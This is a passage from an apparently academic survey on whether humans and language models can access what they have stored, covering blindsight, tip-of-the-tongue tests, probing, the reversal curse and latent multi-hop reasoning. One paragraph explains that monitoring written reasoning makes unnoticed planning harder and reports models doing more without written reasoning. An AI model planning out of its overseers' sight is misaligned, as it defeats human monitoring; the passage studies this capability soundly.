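Unconscious learning could still be demonstrated under Shanks and St. John's conditions. They cite an experiment in which people saw two kinds of picture, one of which came before an electric shock, while moving a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. The pointer measured exactly what there was to learn, at the time when people were using that knowledge. Some people never indicated a stronger expectation of shock after one kind of picture, and their skin responses did not differ between the two kinds either. A difference in these people's skin responses would have been good evidence of learning without awareness.

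In 2014 Ben Newell and Shanks expanded the conditions to four. A test of awareness should be reliable, cover only relevant information, come as soon as possible after the behaviour, and provide cues as good as those available during the behaviour. They applied these conditions to research on decision-making and again found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence.

A test can also fail to detect awareness because too few people took it. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks looked at experiments in which people find a target faster in layouts they have seen before, apparently without recognising the layouts. Most of the experiments had found no significant recognition, but the pooled results showed some.

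The neuroscientist Paul Reber (2013) sees a problem in defining a kind of memory by the absence of awareness, since nobody can prove that awareness is absent. Defining kinds of memory by the brain systems they depend on is more precise, but he acknowledges that this does not directly explain how the kinds differ in operation. It also would not show what else can use a piece of knowledge, so it cannot replace tests of access.

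### Blindsight and cautious answers

People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes. They say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when an experimenter makes them guess about objects there, they do much better than chance. Visual information appears to influence their guesses but not what they say they see.

Ian Phillips has argued that these people have faint and degraded conscious vision, and are reluctant to call it seeing. To see how much difference such caution can make, suppose that a flash of light raises a signal in the brain from an average of 0 to an average of 1.5 units, and that the signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A cautious person who reports a flash only when the signal is above 3 units will report about 7% of flashes. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments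 contained the flash, the person can pick the one with the stronger signal and will be right about 86% of the time. The same signal produces both results, so the person has access to the same information in both tests.

Something more than caution probably limited one patient's reports. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his ability to detect a stimulus separately from his willingness to say "yes". He detected it better when he had to choose which of two moments it appeared in than when he had to say whether it appeared, whereas people with normal vision did equally well on both tasks. Caution may still explain part of the gap between what other patients detect and what they report.

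Language models can also be cautious or overconfident, depending on how developers trained them. A test of what they have stored should not rely on what they claim to know.

### Words that a model cannot name

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can be in something like the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people cannot produce a word but would recognise it and can often guess its first letter. The test works much like Tulving and Pearlstone's.

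Researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model from 2024, for the word that means the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times. Given four options, it picked the right answer, "unilateralism", in all four orders the researchers tried. When they told it that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. It never did so in 20 more attempts without the letter, or when they gave it a wrong letter.

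This example is unusually clear. To find out how common the pattern is, the researchers collected 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words with definitions, and reworded the definitions so that the models could not complete a dictionary entry from memory. They tested four models from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1. Because a model's answers vary, each model had 21 attempts at each word. A model that produces a word 10% of the time has a 35% chance of missing it in 10 random attempts, but a 12% chance in 20.

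The models failed all 21 times on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words, but they recognised most of these words. Leaving out unclear cases, they recognised 11.2 words for every one they did not in English, and 4.9 in Chinese.

A model can pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option best fits the definition, even if it could never have produced the word. The researchers measured this by replacing the right answer with another word that roughly fitted. Models chose the replacement 28–41% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They chose the right answer, when it was available, 48–61 percentage points more often than the replacement, so they were not only ruling out bad options. But the researchers used recognition to sort failures and based their main conclusion on the first-letter test.

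For that test they took words that a model had not produced in any of the 21 attempts and gave it 20 more attempts, with or without a hint. The hint was the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of these words that the models then produced.

| What the model received | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, with no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
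| The correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| A wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The second row should be compared with the first, because the model finds some words just by making more attempts. The correct hint added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Some definitions might fit several words, and the letter would then only indicate which one the researchers wanted. Three people therefore checked the English words and confirmed 330 whose definitions had only one good answer. For these, the hint also added about 50 points.

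### What the first letter reaches

A letter might also help a model assemble a plausible word that it had never stored. To test this, the researchers gave models the first letters of invented words. The models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. However, the instructions asked for a real word, which weakens this evidence.

They also gave the models the first letter of a decoy, a real word that was not the answer. Models sometimes produced the decoy when given its letter, but they produced the right answer more often when given the answer's letter: two to three times as often in English, and 1.6 to 2 times as often in Chinese. So the letter does not simply make a model say any word that begins with it.

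Xia and colleagues could not establish how the models find the word. The letter may help a model to retrieve a word that it already links to the definition. Or the model may search among words beginning with "u" for one that fits, which would also explain why it produces the decoys less often. In English, models preferred the right answer even to decoys that fitted the definition equally well. This supports the retrieval explanation, but the comparison used only 44 words, and the models showed no such preference in Chinese.

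Either way, the model needs stored knowledge of the word. If it searches, it needs the meaning of "unilateralism" to recognize that the word fits. It might have learned to get from the word to its meaning but not from the meaning to the word. This is still a problem of access, although the model would never have learned the link from meaning to word.

The Chinese results are weaker in other ways. The researchers made the recognition test harder by using options closer in meaning, and also required each model to define the word correctly. On the four models tested this way, recognised words still outnumbered unrecognised ones by 3.9 to 1 in English, but by only 1.7 to 1 in Chinese. When the researchers counted a failure on either test, or an unclear result, as a failure to recognise, the English ratio fell to 1.7 to 1 and the Chinese ratio to 0.65 to 1. In many of the Chinese failures, the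 model may therefore lack the knowledge. The two languages are hard to compare, however, because the Chinese words came from a Taiwanese dictionary and the researchers used mainland sources to judge how common they were.

Recognition also did not cleanly separate the two kinds of failure. Given the first letter, the models recalled some words they had failed to recognise, though fewer than they recalled from the words they had recognised. This fits Tulving's finding that a good cue can produce recall where recognition fails, and it suggests that some stored words are easier for a model to reach than others.

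### Whether models report the difference

The researchers also let the models answer with the word, say it was on the tip of their tongue, or say they did not know it. Qwen2.5-72B again gave "isolationism" for the definition of "unilateralism". When the researchers told it this was wrong and offered the same choices, it said it did not know the word, although it had recognised "unilateralism" every time.

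Across the models, tip-of-the-tongue reports were about equally likely for recognised and unrecognised words. The odds of a report were 1.06 times as high for recognised words, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50. Reports and recognition could therefore be modestly related, but the reports were of little use for telling which words a model had stored.

How often a model reported that a word was just out of reach depended more on who made the model than on how many words it recognised but could not name. In a wider comparison of 14 models, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported this state 4 times in English and Mistral's 7B model 1,468 times, while the number of words that a model recognised but could not name varied only about fourfold. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Mistral's model had hundreds of words just out of reach and Google's had almost none.

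### Facts that a model states only in some contexts

The first-letter hint brought out only 2% of the answers to 300 questions that were not about vocabulary. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of hint. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one, which the models had probably seen in training. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it or answer a question about it when given the passage, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two of these asked for the fact in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked for it in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

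The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first, and 11–12% even when they could write out some reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, nearly the same share as from the most visited. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85% from the most visited.

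Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined it. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would be counted as storing 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, even though every test was equally hard for it. In practice, results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the gap still overstates how much knowledge is out of reach.

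The reverse questions are better evidence because there were as many of them as direct questions. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. On multiple-choice versions, the models did at least roughly as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. They could evidently use the connection in both directions when the answer was among the options, but had more trouble producing the answer in reverse.

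Writing out reasoning first helped mainly with facts that the models had stored. Models designed for such reasoning then got right 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions did not require several steps of inference, so the researchers think the reasoning mostly helped the models find the answer. It may bring up related material that leads to the fact, as the category names did in the Toronto study.

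### Answers that can be read from activations

Other researchers look for stored facts inside a model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three small models could say with what a probe could read from their activations. For each of about 1,700 questions they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured the model's knowledge of the answer as

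K = correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order ÷ all correct–incorrect pairs

which is 1 when every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The researchers first ranked the answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 9B was to generate them. "BMW" had a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and only three of the eight pairs were ranked correctly, so K was 3/8. They then asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability it gave to "True", which raised K to 5/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model had not written "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

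On average, the probe's score for K was 40% higher than the best score from the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a probe to choose among 30 answers a model had given to the same question. The probe helped little when the model was usually right. When the model mostly gave one wrong answer, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, choosing with the probe sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

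Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect correct answers on one task, then tested them on another. The probes rarely did better on the new task than a simple method based on the model's output probabilities, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. So the probes had not found a general record of what the model takes to be true.

### Information that the model never uses

A probe may do well because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label. A probe that learns the random labels as easily as the real ones is probably memorising, so its success is weak evidence about the model. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using a very simple probe and keeping the test facts out of its training data, so the probe could not have learned there that Volvo makes the B58.

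A probe can also find information that is present in a model but that the model doesn't use. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to dropping the letters of a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Activations can carry traces of the input, or results from earlier steps that no later step uses, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" information. The probe connects this information to an output that the model does not have. Because the information guides nothing the model does, it does not count as knowledge, even inaccessible knowledge.

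A probe may predict a model's behaviour by detecting something other than the model's knowledge. Xia and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would fail to name a word. The probes did better than chance, but how often the other five models failed on the same word was a more accurate predictor. The probes may therefore have detected that a word was difficult, rather than anything about what that particular model had stored.

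Researchers can check whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes mixed results from such experiments. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies the method to models that count objects in pictures. Near the end of the calculation, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but swapping in activations from a different picture did not affect the answer. Earlier in the calculation, the same kind of swap changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. Researchers who relied only on probes would have picked the wrong part of the network.

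*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. The researchers separated activations into many component patterns and found that the patterns a probe relied on could differ substantially from those that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". Because a large enough change to almost anything can disrupt an answer, they also changed random patterns for comparison and checked whether the model still wrote coherently.

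Changing activations can also give misleading results. The change may leave some of the target information in place, so that the model appears not to need it, or may damage other information, so that the model appears to need something it does not. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore proposes measuring both how completely a change affects its target and how much it affects everything else.

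Gekhman and colleagues, like Orgad and colleagues, read activations without changing them in this way, so their probes do not show that the models use what the probes found. Gekhman and colleagues' better evidence of access is that the models ranked answers more accurately when asked whether each one was true than when generating an answer. This shows that one of a model's processes can use knowledge that another cannot fully use. Giving a model a first letter or a Wikipedia passage provides similar evidence, because the model itself then produces the missing word or fact.

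## Whether use in new cases shows access

Prompting a model with a first letter or a Wikipedia passage can show that it has stored a fact, but not what else it can do with that fact. Researchers test this with new cases, which can be new in either of two ways.

A new case may be a new item in a familiar task, as when Reber's participants sorted unfamiliar strings. A narrow specialisation can do this extremely well because the same process handles every item. A new task requires a different process to use the knowledge, so only success at a new task is evidence of wider access in Rozin's sense.

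Someone who knows that Anya Briar Forger, an invented person, was born on October 2, 1996 can repeat that fact, answer a reworded question about it, work out whether Anya is older than a friend, name her when asked who was born on that date, and combine the date with another fact, such as who was president at the time. Language models do some of these tasks far better than others.

### Repeating a fact and answering a question about it

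Anya comes from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose answers the models could have learned only from the biographies.

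The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted how the fact began more than 99% of the time. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and a model more than five times as large did no better. Over half of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies.

Probes suggested that the models had tied the employer to everything that came before it in the biography, so "Anya" alone was not enough to bring it up. Just after the person's name, a probe could identify the employer only 2% of the time, but just before the employer's name it was almost always right. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, probes could read all six facts near the start of a biography, and the models answered 96.6% of the questions correctly. Varied biographies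 of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one, so the models had evidently learned a better way of storing this kind of fact, and not just more about particular people.

### Using a fact without stating it

Answering a reworded question still requires only the fact itself. In a companion paper with the same main title, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) asked models about things that follow from the fact. The models could already state nearly everyone's birth date and subject, and the researchers fine-tuned them on new kinds of question. Some questions were about birth months. Others were about a "luckiness" score that the researchers had given each of 100 subjects, such as 28 for communications and 99 for music. The models had to learn these scores from the fine-tuning questions.

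The models either answered immediately or wrote down the relevant fact first, such as "October". The table gives their accuracy on questions about people who were not among the 25,000 in their practice questions.

| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54% | 76% | 97% |
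| Is A's subject luckier than B's? | 51% | 52% | 96% |
| How much luckier is A's subject? | 1% | 1% | 89% |

There are only 12 months, so a model that could use the month freely should need about a dozen examples to learn which are even-numbered. Practice with written facts hardly helped the models compare subjects when they didn't write the facts out. GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities in one test 99% of the time, but for those born between 1900 and 1950, it correctly identified the older of two only 71% of the time.

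Some of the small models could give Anya's full date of birth but not the year alone. American dates put the year last, and the models seemed able to produce it only after writing the month and day.

For a similar reason, a language model may spell a word correctly but miscount its letters. These models read text in chunks, many of which are several letters long or whole words. The system that Allen-Zhu and Li used turns "October" into one chunk. The model receives a number that stands for this chunk, so its input does not contain the seven letters. It can still learn the spelling from texts that spell words out. When it spells "October", it needs only one letter at a time, and the letters it has already written help it keep its place. To count the "o"s without writing the letters out, it has to recall all seven, compare each with "o" and keep a total before it answers. Its knowledge of the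 spelling may therefore be usable for spelling but not for counting. Counting is much easier if it first writes the letters out separately, because each one then becomes part of the text it is reading.

### Reversing a fact

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 different wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the latter case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. However, models could easily reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt.

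Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same thing. Even when given all six facts about a person, their models almost never produced the name. Training on five varied biographies of each person had worked well for ordinary questions, but it made no difference here because the name still came before the facts.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversal has to mean more than swapping the ends of a sentence. All dogs are mammals, but a model should not conclude that all mammals are dogs. Family relationships are a fair test because they can be reversed. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, Berglund and colleagues then gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, and it succeeded only 33% of the time. Part of that gap may come from training GPT-4 not to reveal information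 about private individuals. The researchers also could not see GPT-4's training text, so they treat this result as tentative. They suspect that the text named the parent first less often than the child.

Researchers can avoid the problem by training models differently. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model trained to fill in missing passages scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama, an ordinary language model, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also made models much better at reversals by training them on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

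A model may succeed after such training because it has learned a second fact, not because two processes now share the first. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that could answer in both directions and found little sign of a single stored fact. The models appeared to store "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A" separately.

### Combining two facts

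Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could state each fact, and could usually state where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, even after training to answer such questions directly about 450 other couples.

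The models could sometimes combine facts in easier conditions, doing better than chance when both facts were in the prompt or had always appeared in the same training document. Success with a shared document is weaker evidence of combining, because a model could have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. Questions that linked an invented fact to a real one give better evidence. Llama 3 8B learned, for instance, that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to say who created that language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly if it could combine everything it knew, but it answered about 20% correctly.

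Real facts alone make a poor test, because a model's training text may have included the answer near the name mentioned in the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States only because it associates her with that country.

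In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tried to avoid this with questions that combine facts in less natural ways, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-fact questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

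Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, asked it for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Subramani identified the inventor as the man Belgrade's airport is named after, and lengthened the question by describing the city indirectly. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model.

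| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's perfect score in the top row means it could use the length of a surname without writing out the letters, though it may have remembered the length instead of counting. Sol's failures could come from any step. The last row is the most informative about access because Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, yet its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it also had to use that fact.

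One possible reason is the order in which a model calculates. A transformer works through a fixed series of stages, called layers, and if it identifies Russ's wife in a late layer, it may already have passed the layer that stores her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by training the first fact into earlier layers than the second, but the models still could not combine them. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once.

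These results matter for AI safety because people can monitor a model's written reasoning. If a model had to write down every intermediate fact, planning something unnoticed would be harder. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But Subramani cites early indications that Astra can complete, without written reasoning, some tasks that take people 30 minutes, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models.

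### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can often do more with a fact in its prompt than with one it learned by fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With all of Berglund and colleagues' statements in its prompt, the model got nearly every reversal right. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, even though it only had to choose among four names. It did worse than guessing because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training.

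They also built a more realistic body of knowledge, with 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced all the words with nonsense ones. The model might learn that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that "abmes" are "rony" (warm-blooded). Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also reach the answer through related facts. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better, both for reversals and for inferring, for example, that gruds are rony. It hardly helped when the training text contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer everything else.

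The model can reverse a fact in its prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning is not a general inability to reverse facts. Many later steps of the calculation can draw directly on a fact in the prompt, because it is part of the input. But a fact in the weights has an effect only when something in the input activates it, and the question "who directed this film?" may not activate what the model learned about Daphne Barrington.

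Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the difference by expanding the training text. They gave a model the training documents in its prompt, had it write rewordings, reversals and inferences, and added these to the original text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text often gave better results than putting the documents in the prompt. This resembles Karmiloff-Smith's representational redescription, except that the model recoded documents in its prompt rather than what it already knew.

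### Whether the model stored the fact in the wrong form

These failures may therefore result from how training stores facts, not from any barrier to reaching them. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) makes the strongest case for this. Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It says so when asked, but if asked for her country's head of state, it may name the head of state of her old country. In a quarter to a half of their errors on such questions, models answered with the new fact itself, which in this example would be "Japan". Shi concludes that fine-tuning stores "Japan" as a word to say rather than as a country the model can use in the next step of its reasoning.

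Shi tested this by comparing two patterns of activations. One, h, comes at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The other, e, comes from the unaltered model when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The difference between them is

‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

which is 0 if they are identical. In one layer of the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, it was typically 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterwards, so learning to say "Japan" had not brought the phrase any closer to meaning Japan. When Shi replaced h with e and changed nothing else, the model's accuracy on these questions roughly doubled. The process that finds a head of state was working, but it was receiving the wrong country.

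Shi then trained the model to reduce this difference as well. The difference fell to 0.16, and the model answered 71% of the two-fact questions, compared with about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. It answered only 54% of similar questions about facts it had known before. Two other models also improved, and none of the three models had practised two-fact questions. The method relies on the model already having a pattern for Japan, so it does not explain what went wrong with Russ and Hay, who were both invented.

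Shi's results are good evidence about the cause of the failure, but they don't show that the knowledge is accessible. A fact that a model can state but not reason with is not very accessible in Rozin's sense, whatever the cause. We would also expect the form to matter under Karmiloff-Smith's theory.

The objection is stronger when nothing suggests that the model stored the relevant connection. After a single biography, the models had little that linked Anya's name directly to her employer, and no amount of fine-tuning on questions could bring out a link they had not stored. Reversal is harder to classify. A printed phone book contains the owner of every number, but finding the owner from the number means reading through the book. A model that knows everyone's birth date could find Anya from hers by going through the names, if it had a way to list them.

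GPT-4 could usually continue a passage but had great trouble producing the sentence before it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, it got the next sentence right 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. With a Bible verse, it could use a better method, which was to write down the verse's number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number.

### What writing adds

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why written reasoning helps models even when a question needs only one fact. They turned reasoning on and off in the same models, so the weights didn't change. Reasoning helped all three models on two sets of questions, and often helped more when each model had up to 100 attempts. Reasoning therefore brought out answers that the models hardly ever produced without it.

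Part of the benefit did not depend on what the models wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26.2% on the harder set, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the additional computation mattered. Beyond a certain length, more filler made the answers worse.

The content of the recalled facts mattered too. With reasoning off, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal, but it could when it had first listed the other kings. The researchers took such facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning off, which recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Wrong facts lowered accuracy. On the harder set, 41% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, but only 26% when at least one was wrong.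 Part of this gap arose because some questions were harder than others, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Models do not always reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts but did not help with mathematics. Further training could teach them to recall more.

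One can argue that the knowledge was accessible all along. Nobody gives the model the king's name, and "Let me think." contains no information about Nepal. The model only needs more time, and we would not say that a person lacks access to a name because they cannot recall it instantly. On this view, tests that demand an immediate answer measure how quickly the model can use its knowledge rather than whether it has access to it.

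The argument that writing creates the access is that before a model writes "October", it may be able to use the month only to produce that word. Once the model has written it, the month is part of the input, and the model can use it like any other fact in a prompt. The text then works like the check marks on Dennett's shoeboxes, turning something the model would have to find inside itself into something it can read. Wrong facts also do harm, which suggests that the model relies on what it has written.

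Filler text offers a way to decide between these arguments, because it gives a model more computation without stating the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li tried padding the answers with meaningless words and noticed no difference, so their small models apparently needed to write the fact. When Greenblatt had Gemini 3 Pro read the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-fact questions and from 18% to 34% on three-fact ones. Gemini could evidently reach and combine more facts than its immediate answers suggested, without stating any of them.

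Where filler is not enough, whether the system has access depends on what one counts as the system. The small models cannot use the birth month to answer a question about even months in a single run of their calculation, but they can with the help of text they write. The model produces this text itself, whereas a separate program would have to search McClelland's balance network for an answer. It seems reasonable to say that the model and its text together have access, but to a lower degree than if the model could use the month at once, because they succeed only if the model writes down the right fact.

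## Whether stating a rule shows understanding of it

A model can often do more with a fact once it has written the fact down. A written rule should be even more useful, because it covers cases that nobody has listed. But stating a rule and using it are separate abilities, and a person or model can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Can state the rule | Cannot state the rule |
|---|---|---|
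| **Can use it** | Someone who balances a seesaw with the formula and can write it down | Native speakers who say "big red ball" |
| **Cannot use it** | Children who recited principles of arithmetic but broke them in sums | Someone who has never met the rule |

Rozin's theory deals with people like the native speakers, but the children who recited principles of arithmetic raise a different problem. If people or models can often state rules they cannot use, stating a rule is poor evidence of understanding it.

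### Use without statement

Linguists still argue about which rule native speakers follow when they order adjectives, but researchers can choose the rule they train a language model to follow. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, trained GPT-3 to sort strings of five words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". After training, it labelled over 90% of strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. It did so even on strings altered to reveal whether it was using a slightly different rule, for example by replacing "cat" with "gato".

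Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3 to state the rules, it failed on all 200 test items. They then trained it on correct statements of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the rules correctly, and it stated only one of the other three correctly more than 15% of the time.

GPT-3 may not have been using the exact rule the researchers had in mind. When they left trick strings with added formatting out of its training, it reached 90% on such strings for only three of the ten rules. If it was using a narrower rule, asking for the intended one breaks Shanks and St. John's condition that a test must target the information that guides performance. The researchers reduced this problem by accepting any statement that matched what the model did.

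In another experiment, they put the labelled examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. The table shows results for the three kinds of rule that each model sorted best.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary strings | 99% | 100% |
| Sorting trick strings | 90% | 93% |
| Choosing the right statement from two | 45% | 100% |
| Stating the rule | 7% | 72% |

The two models sorted the strings about equally well, so their sorting accuracy was almost no use for predicting how much they would differ at stating the rule. GPT-4's success at stating it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could access what it used to sort the strings, because the examples were in its prompt and it could have worked out the rule from them as any reader could.

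Choosing between two statements of a rule does not require finding the right words, so failing at it is better evidence of limited access than failing to compose an explanation. The fine-tuned GPT-3 beat chance on this test for about half of the ten rules. Some of what it had learned seems to have influenced its choices, though not enough for it to write a rule itself. On the ability view, the model can sort strings but lacks the separate ability to state the rule. Someone who holds the internal-structure view would want to know how the model sorts strings before concluding anything from its failure to state the rule.

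### What children show with their hands

Someone who can neither use a rule nor state it may still have some knowledge of it. Church and Goldin-Meadow (1986) gave children aged five to eight some of Piaget's tasks, such as judging whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it from a tall, thin glass into a short, wide dish. Many thought it did. Some said the glass was taller while moving their hands apart to show the width of the dish.

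A child can see why the amount stays the same by noticing that the extra width makes up for the lost height. These children mentioned only the height, but their gestures showed that they had registered the width too. Children whose gestures often differed from their words also gained more from later instruction, which suggests that the gestures reflected something they were almost able to use.

A child might be tracing the shape of the dish without connecting it to the question. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) found better evidence with older children and arithmetic problems. Children who showed a method for solving a problem only in their gestures later gave higher ratings to answers that method would produce. The rating task involved no gesturing, so the knowledge was available to at least one process besides gesturing.

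By Rozin's standard, these children had partial access to a method they did not state. A defender of the ability view can credit them with recognising the answers. On the internal-structure view, the gestures are indirect evidence of how they represented the problem. None of the three views supports treating a child who fails both tests as knowing nothing.

### From distances to the name of a city

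If a model can both use a rule and state it, it may have learned the two abilities separately. To exclude this possibility, researchers can train the model on text that never states the rule. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) did this with five cities, giving each a meaningless name. In one training example, the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney was 16,900 km.

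A few distances are enough to work out where such a city is. If it is about 5,840 km from New York, it lies on a circle around New York. If it is also about 9,710 km from Tokyo, it lies on a second circle, around Tokyo, and the two circles cross only near Paris and in the Pacific southwest of Mexico. The Pacific point is about 10,000 km from Sydney and Paris is much farther, so a third distance, from Sydney, shows that the city is Paris.

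The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of distance or direction for each city. They added small errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not rely on a nearby city. The fine-tuned model could estimate distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 km.

They then asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt contained no distances, and the model did not write out any reasoning and had not been trained on this kind of question. On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. When asked about a typical food, with foods from neighbouring countries as the other options, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

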